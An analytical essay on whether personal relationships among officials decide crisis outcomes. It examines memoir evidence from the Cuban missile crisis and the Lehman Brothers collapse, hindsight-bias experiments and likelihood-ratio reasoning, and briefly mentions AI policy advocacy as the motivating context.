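# Hindsight and Selection Bias in Crediting Personal Ties for Crisis Outcomes

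## The claim that personal ties decide crises

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Selection bias arises when the cases someone studies differ systematically from the cases they want to learn about. Both are relevant to the belief, common among people who have managed financial panics, epidemics, wars and natural disasters, that personal relationships among the people in charge decided how the crisis ended. The belief may well be right, but many people formed it by looking back on events they took part in and whose endings they knew, which makes it hard to judge what caused the outcome.

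The belief that personal ties decide crises now has some influence in arguments about artificial intelligence. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and *crunch time* means the last months or few years before it arrives. Some people who expect a crunch time advise building relationships with officials, legislators and their staff before it starts, and cite past crises as a reason. Writers on AI safety have also used "crunch time" for the whole of this century, but this advice relies on the narrower sense.

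### Who makes the claim

People who claim that personal ties decide crises cite the financial crisis of 2008 as an example. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, had studied financial panics and the Great Depression as an academic. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, brought experience of markets and policy and many contacts. In this account, the three already had what they needed between them when there was no time left to think. They describe Anthony Fauci's role in 2020 in the same way. He had led the US government's infectious-disease institute since the 1980s, and when COVID-19 came he drew on decades of expertise and relationships all at once. People can describe Fauci this way without judging whether he used them well.

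*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 essay by gabsherm on how advocates could shape AI law after a disaster, makes the claim about legislation. Congress often passes sweeping laws quickly after a crisis, and the essay argues that their content depends "almost entirely" on which proposals had already been written, which relationships already existed, and whom legislators already trusted.

Emergency managers have held the same view for much longer, and tell each other that a disaster is no time to exchange business cards. ICMA, the international association of city and county managers, published a blunter version from Leonard Johns, who worked on crisis management at the FBI before he became police chief of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. He said the place to meet your partners for the first time is not "in the middle of a smoking hole". A contributor to Government Technology's *Contacts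 Are Key in Emergency Management* added that swapping cards and filing them is not enough, since someone has to maintain the relationship afterwards.

People in the military say that nobody can "surge" trust, meaning rush it to the scene as a navy rushes ships. The saying goes back at least to October 2007, when the heads of the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard applied it to partner nations in the Department of the Navy's *A Cooperative Strategy for 21st Century Seapower* (2007). *Sea Services Unveil New Maritime Strategy* (Garamone, 2007) reports that Admiral Gary Roughead, the chief of naval operations, repeated it when he presented the strategy to delegates from 98 countries. He also said he wanted young sailors to get to know members of other navies before meeting them on a joint operation. In a later report carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service, he called personal trust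 the cornerstone of maritime cooperation. The saying has therefore been applied both to alliances between states and to acquaintance between individuals, which are rather different things.

### Presence, use and effect

Someone who says that relationships mattered in a crisis could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the people involved already knew each other. A stronger one is that they used those ties, for instance by phoning a friend instead of filing a request. The strongest is that the crisis would have ended differently without the ties, and the evidence people offer tends not to establish this.

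*Social Capital*, a 2005 column in Government Executive, describes the response to the earthquake that struck the San Francisco area in October 1989. Frank Jordan, the city's police chief, was at Candlestick Park for the World Series when it hit. Soon afterwards he was surveying the damage from an FBI helicopter, a Navy hospital ship was standing by across the bay, and the highway patrol had told him it was ready to help. Jordan knew the people at these agencies and recalled that they could coordinate very quickly. This is decent evidence that the ties existed and some evidence that he used them. The column then claims that this trust "mattered", much as the lack of it mattered after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but offers no support for that claim. It does not compare Jordan with a police chief whom the FBI did not know, or estimate how much harm a slower start would have caused.

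The same column also contains two rival explanations. Jordan and the federal agencies had planned together for such an event, and the plan might have worked even between people who had never socialized. After Katrina, critics stressed that officials of the Federal Emergency Management Agency lacked experience and qualifications. The columnist mentioned this criticism, then argued that a key thing the officials lacked was personal connection with people in the disaster area. That may have been so, but unqualified officials with many friends on the Gulf Coast might also have done badly.

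gabsherm's cases have a similar gap. The Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bank rescue of 2008, took its terms largely from a three-page Treasury proposal that gabsherm dates to months before the crisis. A 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents drew on more than 80 recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the backbone of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11. These are three pieces of evidence that ready-made proposals matter. Relationships enter in a single remark, that all three laws came out of relationships inside government, and gabsherm identifies no two people whose acquaintance shaped any of them. Nor do relationships among insiders say much about what an outside advocate could gain from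 making friends in Congress. In fairness, gabsherm presents the claim as a hypothesis to test, and promises fuller case studies.

The general statements of the claim rest mostly on experience. In Holdeman (2019), *It Begins and Ends with Relationships*, Eric Holdeman, a former head of emergency management for King County, Washington, rated himself an 11 out of 10 for how much he values personal relationships and admitted that he was perhaps the wrong person to write a balanced column on them. He suspected that younger managers value relationships less than his own generation did, but he offered only personal observation as evidence and cited no figures for the benefit of relationships. Akhtar and Klavans (2025), two consultants at IBM, put the claim about as strongly as possible, writing that relationships "determine the effectiveness of a response". They based this on a panel at which senior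 practitioners shared stories and observations.

Academic work can have the same limit. In *Analysis of Informal Networking in Emergency Management*, Peterson and Besserman (2010) noted that there was little data on what practitioners think of informal networks and set out to collect experts' views. Such views can show that experienced people believe ties matter, but not that responses with stronger ties went better.

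Practitioners' testimony is still probably the best evidence available on which ties exist and how they are used, because practitioners see who calls whom and outsiders often don't. They have no such advantage in judging whether those ties changed the outcome. Jordan knew the people at the FBI when the earthquake happened, so he couldn't observe what would have happened if he hadn't known them.

### What exactly would have to be different

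The claim about that other earthquake is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened had one stated thing been different. That difference needs to be specified carefully. "Without their relationship, the crisis would have ended badly" could refer to a case where the two officials were strangers or enemies, where one of them was less able, or where the two agencies had no telephone line between them. A speaker can switch from one of these cases to another without noticing.

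So a *personal tie*, in what follows, is a relationship between two particular people which they formed before the crisis and which would not pass to whoever replaced either of them in office. The *tie effect* is the difference between how a crisis ended and how it would have ended had the same people held the same posts as strangers. If Y stands for the outcome, scored so that higher is better, then

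tie effect = Y(with the tie) − Y(same people, same posts, strangers).

When personal ties are present in a crisis, we can observe how it turned out but not how it would have turned out without them. The ties can have no effect, or they can make the outcome worse, since friends may go easy on each other's mistakes or leave out people they don't know.

Holdeman describes the clause about replacement from experience. In what he calls the "Emergency Manager's Curse", an emergency manager finally builds a strong relationship with the right person in an organization, then that person retires, loses an election or changes jobs, and the manager has to start again with the successor. The manager loses the personal tie but keeps everything that goes with the two offices, such as the successor's duty to answer the manager's call.

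The definition holds the people and the posts fixed because ties rarely occur without other factors, such as office, expertise and reputation. A Treasury secretary and a Federal Reserve chair will talk during a banking crisis whoever they are, because their jobs require it. Bernanke would have known just as much about the Great Depression had he never met Paulson. Fauci's case is harder to separate into these factors, since someone who stays in one post for decades accumulates expertise, public standing and friendships together. His successor would have inherited the institute but little else. Even so, a good reputation with people he had never met is not a tie, because a tie is a relationship between two particular people. gabsherm's list rightly separates relationships from trusted people.

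Interpersonal skill is also distinct from personal ties. By the 1980s, specialists in emergency management had come to think that a program's success depended mainly on its manager's interpersonal skills and less on technical ones. This view doesn't necessarily support the claim about ties, because a manager who is good at winning people over can also win over strangers, and may therefore need old friends less than a clumsy manager does.

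Formal channels are the last factor to separate from personal ties. When Roughead explained how navies had managed to work together after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, he spoke of developing relationships, procedures and methods. Joint exercises produce all three at once, so a fleet that has exercised with its partners will have both friends aboard the other ships and a shared manual. After poor coordination in the large wildfires of the early 1970s, California's fire services got the incident command system, a standard scheme of roles and lines of authority, so that crews from several departments could fight one fire together. A scheme like that accounts for part of the coordination that people credit to personal ties.

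The saying about surging trust is a bolder claim than it sounds. It concerns the second term in the equation and implies that strangers in the same posts could not have come to trust each other fast enough. That may be true, but strangers in a crisis meet on the first day and have strong reasons to cooperate, so the tie effect is only the part of the gap they fail to close after that. The usual view is that networks depend on informal trust that members build over a long time. In *Leveraging Collaborative Networks in Infrequent Emergency Situations*, Moynihan (2005) asked how networks can be effective in emergencies that happen too rarely for members to build such trust. If some are, then strangers can at least sometimes do what the saying denies.

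### From the tie to the outcome

People who believe in ties usually have a mechanism in mind, and it has several steps:

1. Two people have a personal tie.
2. Because of it, they get in touch faster, or speak more frankly, than strangers would.
3. Because of that contact, they or their organizations cooperate in a way they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. Because of that cooperation, the crisis ends better.

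Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. The columnist at Government Executive imagined a call that opens with "This is Frank, buddy", against one in which the police chief has to introduce himself and ask a stranger for help. It's easy to believe that the first call goes more smoothly. Whether the stranger would have refused is a separate matter, and whether a refusal would have cost lives is a third. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a tie speeded up contact, 70% confident that the faster contact, if it happened, brought cooperation that would otherwise have been missing, and 50% confident that this cooperation, if it happened, improved the ending. These are invented numbers, and not especially sceptical ones, but their product is about 32%. (A tie could work by other routes, say by making an official reluctant to betray a friend, but those need evidence as well.)

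Whether personal ties improve a crisis outcome depends on whose outcome is measured. Holdeman recalls the "good old boy network", in which managers skipped the chain of command and called people they knew for supplies, and he says that it worked. It surely did for a county that got its pumps quickly. But if those pumps would otherwise have gone to a worse flood two counties over, the personal tie made the outcome worse for the state as a whole.

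In an invented case, the manager of a dam and the mayor of the town below it are old friends. One night the river rises, the mayor calls the manager at home, and the manager promises to cut the flow at once. The town stays dry, and both sincerely say afterwards that their friendship saved it. However, the dam's operating rules require the night crew to close the gates whenever the river at the town passes five metres. The river had passed that mark eleven minutes before the call, and the crew had already started closing them. The friendship was real, the mayor used it, and it made the call quicker and warmer than one between strangers, but the town would have stayed just as dry had the two never met. The tie effect is zero, and an interviewer who spoke only to the two friends could not find that out.

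Friends who come through a crisis together will probably credit the friendship whether or not it changed the outcome, so their account is weak evidence that it did. The strength of evidence can be measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose friends would credit the friendship 90% of the time when it changed the outcome and 75% of the time when it didn't. The ratio is then 1.2, which should move an interviewer who began at 50% to about 55%. A log showing that the manager who granted a friend's request had refused the same request an hour earlier from a deputy mayor he had never met would be stronger evidence. Such a log might turn up one time in ten if the friendship was decisive and one time in a hundred if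 it made no difference. That ratio is 10, which would move the same interviewer from 50% to about 91%.

The statements people usually make about ties lack evidence of the second sort. Holdeman comes closest when he says that managers who phoned a friend knew their request was not sitting in an in-box at some other level of government. But he describes no particular request that got stuck, and he compares phoning a friend with submitting a form. Isolating the effect of a tie requires comparing a friend with a stranger who answers the phone.

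## What memoirs record and leave out

Most of what outsiders know about private calls in a crisis comes from the memoirs, interviews and testimony of the people who made them. Someone giving such an account needs a reason to give it, a view of the events, a memory of them and the freedom to disclose them. All of these affect how important a personal tie looks to the reader.

### How a participant's account takes shape

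Few people who take part in a crisis publish anything about it. Those who do have usually held senior posts, had senior friends, and kept enough of a reputation to find a publisher. A county official who had no senior friends and got his pumps by filling in the form probably won't write a book. Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner each wrote one about 2008, and when Marketplace interviewed them together in 2018, it remarked that each had wanted his own version in print. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, could publish nothing comparable for decades, because he kept the post until 1986 and Soviet diplomats of the time did not write revealing memoirs.

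Memoirists also know most about what happened in their own offices. *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the missile crisis, put the Oval Office at the centre of events, and the National Security Archive (2024) complains that the "thirteen days" version of the crisis ignored Havana altogether. Historians needed declassified documents and two conferences in Havana, in 1992 and 2002, to restore Fidel Castro's independent role to the story. An official in Washington could have written an honest memoir and still overrated Washington's phone calls, because he received none from Havana.

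Joint work has the same problem on a small scale. *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution* (Ross and Sicoly, 2013) begins with two researchers who finish a project together and have to decide who contributed more. Often both think they did. This can happen without vanity, because each saw all of their own work but only some of the other's.

Secrecy also keeps authors from publishing some of what they remember. A former official can usually write that he phoned a friend but may have to leave out what he offered during the call, so readers learn about the friendship and not the offer. He also has something to gain from emphasizing the friendship, because a successor can't share the credit for a personal contact and an employer may still value his contacts.

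### Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. On Saturday 27 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that Washington remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and air defences in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing its pilot. That evening the president sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to meet the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone at the Justice Department. Khrushchev accepted terms on Sunday. If a private contact ever decided a crisis, this meeting is a good candidate.

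Robert Kennedy described his meeting with Dobrynin in *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, a year after his assassination. He wrote that he had refused any bargain over Turkey and had merely told Dobrynin that the president had long wanted the Jupiter missiles out and that they would be gone soon after the crisis. The National Security Archive has published this passage beside the cable Dobrynin sent to Moscow on the night of the meeting. Dobrynin reported that when he asked about Turkey, Kennedy answered that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, needed four or five months, and could say nothing about it in public.

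Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter, explained part of the difference at a conference in Moscow in January 1989. After some prodding from Dobrynin, he confessed that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal. Sorensen had cut this when he edited *Thirteen Days* because the deal was still secret.

Sorensen was protecting a story that the president had started. Fred Kaplan, a columnist for Slate, told WNYC Studios' *Missile Crisis Memories* that the basic version of events came from a magazine article whose author got his information from White House aides, with the president's authorization. The president also gave his predecessors Truman and Hoover a false account, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the deal in writing, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that he and the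 president did not find such correspondence helpful. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) questions whether "trade" is the right word for what happened, but Sorensen's confession leaves little doubt that the book omitted a deal described in the diary.

The surviving participants disagreed even on how many people knew. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people knew besides himself and his brother. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later recalled five people in the room where the president approved the message, Sorensen recalled six, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled nine. Kennedy may have understated the number on purpose, but the other three had no obvious reason to differ.

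Historians can check much of the rest of the book against the president's secret recordings of his advisers, a group known as ExComm. Sheldon Stern, then historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside the group to hear them, and he describes the comparison in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*. He had assumed that *Thirteen Days* was reliable. Arthur Schlesinger, Robert Kennedy's biographer, had called Kennedy a dove from the start, and had found in Kennedy's private papers a remark from the first day that bombing the missile sites would "kill an awful lot of people". On the tape, Robert Kennedy made that remark while arguing that bombing was too weak and that the United States should invade.

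Stern found the same pattern elsewhere. Kennedy wrote that he had backed the blockade, but the tapes show him still pressing for an invasion after the date he gave. He wrote that Rusk was often unable to attend, but Rusk came to 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. He also took credit for the idea of ignoring Khrushchev's demand about Turkey and answering an earlier, milder letter. According to another article at History News Network, other participants and scholars have credited at least three different people with that idea. Sorensen let Kennedy's claim stand when he completed the manuscript. Stern thinks the idea mainly served to hide the trade. Reviewing the published transcripts, Sorensen wrote that he had been wrong to think it highly unlikely that anyone could shed new light on the crisis.

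Robert Kennedy had an election to win when he drafted his memoir. Stern tells a story in which an aide read a draft and said he had thought the president was in charge during the crisis, and Kennedy answered, "He's not running, and I am." Stern heard this from a former White House staff member in 2011, and another version has a different punchline, so it deserves little weight. The memoir's influence is better documented. According to *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007), a heroic view of his role, based on the memoir, still ran through the literature nearly four decades later.

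These corrections considerably change the story of the personal channel. In Kennedy's version, he gave a frank warning and an informal reassurance, and Moscow listened. In Dobrynin's version, Kennedy also brought a concession that Khrushchev had demanded that same morning, and Khrushchev had reason to accept it no matter who delivered it. Kennedy and Dobrynin were also not friends, and some of their earlier meetings had ended in shouting.

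The offer might also have reached Khrushchev by another route. The American Interest traces the solution to a cable from the US ambassador to Turkey, a formal diplomatic channel, and Rusk claimed to have proposed the message that Robert Kennedy carried. The president also had a fallback, in which the United Nations would publicly propose the same trade so that he could accept it. As the National Security Archive notes, he never needed it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

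Part of the story holds up, though. The president chose his brother to deliver a message that had to stay secret, and the next attorney general wouldn't have had that bond with the president. Sending his brother may have helped convince Khrushchev that the offer came from the president, although a secretary of state might have managed that too. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who published the cable in English, argue that Robert Kennedy's confiding manner, together with the concession, succeeded where threats alone might have failed.

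The acquaintance between Kennedy and Dobrynin also helped Dobrynin judge Kennedy's mood. Dobrynin told Moscow that Kennedy was very upset, that he had never seen Kennedy like this before, and that Kennedy wasn't picking fights as he usually did. Someone meeting Kennedy for the first time could not have made that comparison. This is the best evidence in either account that an earlier relationship provided information, and Kennedy could not have put it in his memoir because he didn't know what Dobrynin had noticed. Neither account shows whether anyone in Moscow acted on it.

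Later testimony did more damage to the account of a second private channel. John Scali, a television reporter, had talked during the crisis with Aleksandr Feklisov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy, and for years historians assumed that the Kremlin had used Feklisov to suggest a settlement. A Wilson Center bulletin reports that Feklisov denied this at the same Moscow conference in 1989. His denial is also testimony, and he may have had his own reasons for it, but the older story had lasted for years without his account.

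### Why nobody rescued Lehman Brothers

Robert Kennedy's memoir exaggerated his influence, while the dispute over Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, is about whether officials understated theirs. In an emergency, the Federal Reserve could lend to an investment bank only if the reserve bank making the loan was satisfied with the collateral (assets the lender can keep if the borrower fails to repay). Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner have said for years that Lehman didn't have enough collateral and that they therefore lacked the legal power to save it.

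On 23 September 2008 Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds", and that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He first mentioned insufficient collateral on 7 October. In 2010 he told the commission Congress had set up to investigate the crisis that saving the bank would have required breaking the law, and that he regretted his earlier testimony. In his 2015 memoir, quoted in Fortune (2015), he wrote that he and Paulson "had agreed in advance to be vague" because admitting that they couldn't save Lehman would have frightened the markets.

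Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, rejects this explanation in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016). He reviewed the documents and interviews that the commission and the bankruptcy court's examiner had collected under subpoena. From March until 13 September, Fed staff had analysed Lehman's need for cash, but Ball found little discussion in that record of Lehman's collateral and none of the legal limits on lending. In his 2018 book, he again concludes that officials raised these points only after the bankruptcy. When the commission asked Bernanke for the size of the shortfall in dollars, he did not answer.

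Ball also did the calculation that he thinks the Fed never did. Lehman's assets, realistically valued, were worth about $570 billion. Its debts were about the same size, and $115 billion of them were unsecured and not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded repayment at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion, and after repaying them it could have offered all $570 billion of its assets as security. Ball estimates that Lehman would actually have needed $88 billion to keep going for some weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme accepted.

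The margin in the extreme case is less safe than it sounds, because lenders in a panic value collateral at a discount, and an average discount of more than about 20% would use it up. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the authorities could lawfully have lent to it if it wasn't, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. On the second point, Ball had already argued that the law as it stood in 2008 did not require solvency.

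The officials have kept to their position. In an interview with Marketplace, Bernanke said that a temporary loan works only for a company that is "fundamentally viable", and that Lehman was not. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ten Years On*, Geithner said that they had looked for a willing buyer and lost the last one, Barclays, when British regulators would not let the purchase go ahead. In Brookings' *Ten years after the financial crisis*, Paulson defended his silence on the day of the bankruptcy, arguing that Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, would have collapsed at once if he had been candid. Why they let Lehman fail when they rescued others is a separate dispute.

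In a 2018 column carried by the Sun Journal, Robert Samuelson thought it unfair of Ball to come so close to accusing them of lying, and doubted that a rescue would have ended the panic. But he also thought that Paulson had decided, for personal, political and policy reasons, that failure was the least bad option. Samuelson thereby concedes a good part of Ball's case, because he describes Paulson as making a choice, not simply obeying the law.

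Ball's account of why the officials acted as they did seems stronger than his critics', though a gap in the files is weaker evidence here than it would be in most bureaucracies. Bernanke recalled that the three of them settled the rescue of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, by phone, while he was on a cell phone on his way to his car. They could have discussed the law in the same way, but it is harder to believe that the staff would have left it out of months of analysis. Neither Ball nor his critics can know what would have happened after a rescue.

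Paulson credits the relationships, since in his view getting the right solution done "comes down to people and how people work together". Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision on Lehman, and that Fed officials deferred to him although the law gave the decision to them alone. Their good working relationship may have made it easier to defer, but so may Paulson's office or temperament, and Ball does not claim that friendship was the cause. The agreement to be vague is a clearer example of a drawback of close ties, since it took trust between two officials and left the public misinformed.

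Paulson also described a call to a contact that didn't help. During the Bear Stearns weekend he phoned bankers because he knew so many of them, and he asked the head of Deutsche Bank whether his bank might buy the firm. The banker said no and asked why he should do anything with any American investment bank. People who retell 2008 as a story about relationships tend to leave out that call.

### Experiments on self-serving memory

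Bernanke may sincerely remember a legal obstacle, and Kennedy may have come to believe that he had been a dove. Psychologists can study errors like these when they know what happened. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, ran five experiments with 3,190 participants. Each participant decided five times how to divide money, each time with a different anonymous partner. Participants then took a surprise test, in which they recalled how much they had given on average and earned a bonus for accuracy.

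In the second experiment, the researchers first asked participants how much it would be fair to keep. The 69 people who gave less than their own standard later remembered giving more than they had, with an effect size of 0.54 (about half a standard deviation). The 165 who had met their standard showed almost no bias (0.02). In the third experiment, the bonus shrank with every percentage point of error, but people who had given less than their own standard still overstated their generosity, with an effect size of 0.30.

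The last pair of experiments tested whether guilt was responsible. Some participants chose freely, and others had to copy an earlier participant's choices. Among those forced to break their own standard, people who said they felt no responsibility remembered accurately, while those who felt some responsibility misremembered in their own favour, by 0.50. The researchers could not assign that feeling at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

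The sums were small and the memories only minutes old, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to cabinet officers writing years later. If it does, a memoir might be fairly trustworthy on decisions its author is at peace with and least trustworthy on those he regrets, since most participants had met their own standard and showed no bias. For 2008, accounts of Lehman would be the obvious concern.

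People also misremember relationships. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Way We Were — Maybe* describes a study of newlyweds but doesn't give the number of couples. Benjamin Karney of the University of Florida and his colleagues asked them every six months, for two and a half years, how their marriage had changed. At nearly every interval the couples reported no change or a decline, but at the end they remembered improvement throughout. It is unclear which way officials would err. But a tie counts here only if it existed before the crisis, and two people who became close during one could easily get the date wrong.

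### What memoirs are still good for

*Thirteen Days* gave the public its first indication that the two sides had privately discussed the Jupiter missiles. The White House tapes could not have captured what Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin said at the Justice Department, and the Soviet cable reporting their conversation remained in an archive. The Kennedys had also deliberately avoided a paper trail. Rejecting every memoir as self-serving would discard the evidence on the contacts whose effect is in question.

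Accounts from opposing sides can also support each other. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin each had a government to please, and each described himself as winning an argument about whether American planes had any right to fly over Cuba. But they agree that they met alone, that Kennedy stressed the lost plane and the shortage of time, and that Dobrynin raised Turkey. Khrushchev, in memoirs published in 1974, said that the president had promised to remove missiles from Turkey in exchange, fifteen years before Sorensen admitted it. Khrushchev was less reliable on tone. In an earlier volume, he wrote that Robert Kennedy had warned that the army might overthrow the president, while Dobrynin's cable mentions only generals "itching for a fight".

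Agreement between rivals helps less on whether the relationship mattered, because two negotiators may both enjoy the idea that they saved the world.

### What one memoir, and ten, should do to a belief

Suppose a reader starts out 30% confident that personal ties made a real difference in crises of a certain kind. Suppose also that a participant's memoir would credit ties with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. The second probability is high because the author remembers his own calls best, may have to leave out the offers, and gains from the credit. Both probabilities are invented, but they help show how much a memoir should change the reader's confidence.

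The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, so one memoir should move the reader from 30% to about 36%.

Ten independent accounts would have a much larger effect than one. Each multiplies the odds by about 1.29, so together they multiply them by about 12.3 (using the unrounded ratio), which raises the reader's estimate to about 84%. This result depends heavily on the assumed 70% chance that participants would credit ties even when ties made no difference. If that chance were 85%, ten independent accounts would bring the estimate to only about 43%.

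Independence is the harder condition to meet. Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner have produced three books and at least three joint interviews about the crisis, but these accounts come from at most three independent witnesses. Two of the three had agreed beforehand on what to say about Lehman. Ruth Porat, who interviewed them at the Council on Foreign Relations, called them a "rock-star trio". She had advised the Treasury in 2008, after Paulson phoned the head of Morgan Stanley and asked for his best people.

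When accounts like these are combined, the weight of the second depends on how likely it is given the first. Suppose that once one colleague has credited their relationships, the next would do the same 95% of the time if the claim is true and 94% if it is false. The second account then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. If nine of ten accounts are of this kind, the ten together would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 30% to about 38%, compared with 84% if all ten were independent.

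With the same numbers, a participant who declines to credit ties is much more informative. Participants should do this 10% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, a ratio of one third, which lowers the reader's probability for the claim from 30% to 12.5%. One such account would more than cancel four that credited ties, so an interviewer would learn more from one well-connected official who thinks his contacts made no difference than from four more who think theirs did.

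## How knowing the outcome changes the story

Historians who took no part in a crisis have no reputation to protect in it and no private promises to hide, but they still know how it ended. So do interviewers, readers and, by the time they talk, the participants. For fifty years, psychologists have measured how this knowledge affects judgement. Most of their work concerns how predictable an event seems afterwards, not how much a friendship contributed to it. But knowing the outcome also changes which earlier facts people think important, including personal ties.

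### The Gurkha experiments

The founding experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, which the students were unlikely to know about. Its twelve facts supported different outcomes. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and knew the mountains, while the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

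One group of 20 students read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups of 20 read the same passage with one more sentence, which stated a different ending as fact for each group. The British did win, so Fischhoff told three of these groups something false.

| Ending | Mean probability from students who read no ending | Mean probability from students who read that it happened |
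|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the same test on a 1967 near-riot in Atlanta and on two psychotherapy cases, for 24 comparisons in all. In every one, reading an ending raised the probability readers gave it, by 10.8 points on average. The British victory produced the largest shift of the 24, so it is not typical.

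He also asked how relevant each fact had been to the ending, on a scale from one to seven. In a Hebrew-speaking version, students who read no ending rated the officers' lesson in caution 4.28. Those who read that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Presumably the students who read of a British victory looked for something in the passage to explain it, and the officers' new caution was a plausible explanation.

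A shift like this may be reasonable. Someone who learns that the British won has learned something about the British army, and may infer that victory was more likely than it had looked. Fischhoff conceded that it was hard to say how far the changes were justified, so he gave another 80 students an ending and told them to answer "as you would have had you not known what happened". The correct answers were then those of the students who hadn't been told an ending. On average, the 80 students still rated the ending they had read 9.2 points too high, only slightly less than the 10.8 points for students without that instruction.

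The instruction to ignore the outcome nearly worked for the Gurkha war. Students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who had never read of one. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, and the other three events support him, but the Gurkha war is still a poor example to cite as evidence that people can't ignore a known outcome.

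Historians and interviewers more often have to judge what someone else could have foreseen. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had read none. Knowing the ending made them think that people who did not know it would have found it more likely.

### How large the effect is

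Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone who knows the outcome will rate it likelier than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing made no difference. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. That converts to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses agree fairly well. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also warned that quiz questions about almanac facts can produce unusually large effects, and remembering a crisis is unlike answering such questions.

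FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, with mixed results. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find the bias, and Seda and colleagues concluded that the original has low replicability. A small sample can keep a result from reaching statistical significance, and journals' preference for positive findings may have inflated the pooled figure. A real but modest effect still seems most likely.

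A modest effect from knowing the outcome can make a doubtful claim seem more likely than not when the claim has several steps. The invented chain from tie to outcome used earlier had steps at 90%, 70% and 50%, with a product of about 32%. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If knowing that the crisis ended well doubled the odds at each step, the three figures would become about 95%, 82% and 67%, and their product about 52%. Some of that rise might be legitimate, and nobody has tested whether the doubling applies to steps in a causal chain.

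### Three levels of hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, reviewed a literature of more than 800 papers and divided the bias into three levels:

- *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen").
- *Inevitability* is the belief that events had to turn out as they did ("it had to happen").
- *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could personally have predicted them ("I knew it would happen").

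Hindsight can distort how people see the role of personal ties in three ways. An official may recall telling colleagues that old friendships would carry them through the crisis, when in fact she told them she was worried. She may believe that with those people in charge the crisis could only have ended well. She may also believe that she saw the good outcome coming.

Memory distortion is the easiest form of hindsight bias to demonstrate, because researchers can compare what people recall with what they wrote down. Fischhoff describes a study in which he and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the likelihood of various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, just before the trips took place. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they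 believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Few officials write down such estimates during a crisis, so historians usually can't make this comparison.

The feeling of inevitability comes mainly from what Roese and Vohs call *sensemaking*, explaining an event to oneself in a way that gives it meaning. The bias is stronger when the story is better. Their account draws on Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead accept that many causes can lead to many outcomes, but looking back they focus on the one outcome that occurred and simplify its causes to match. "They trusted each other, so it worked" is a very good story by this standard because it involves only two people and is much shorter than an account of collateral rules, staffing and luck.

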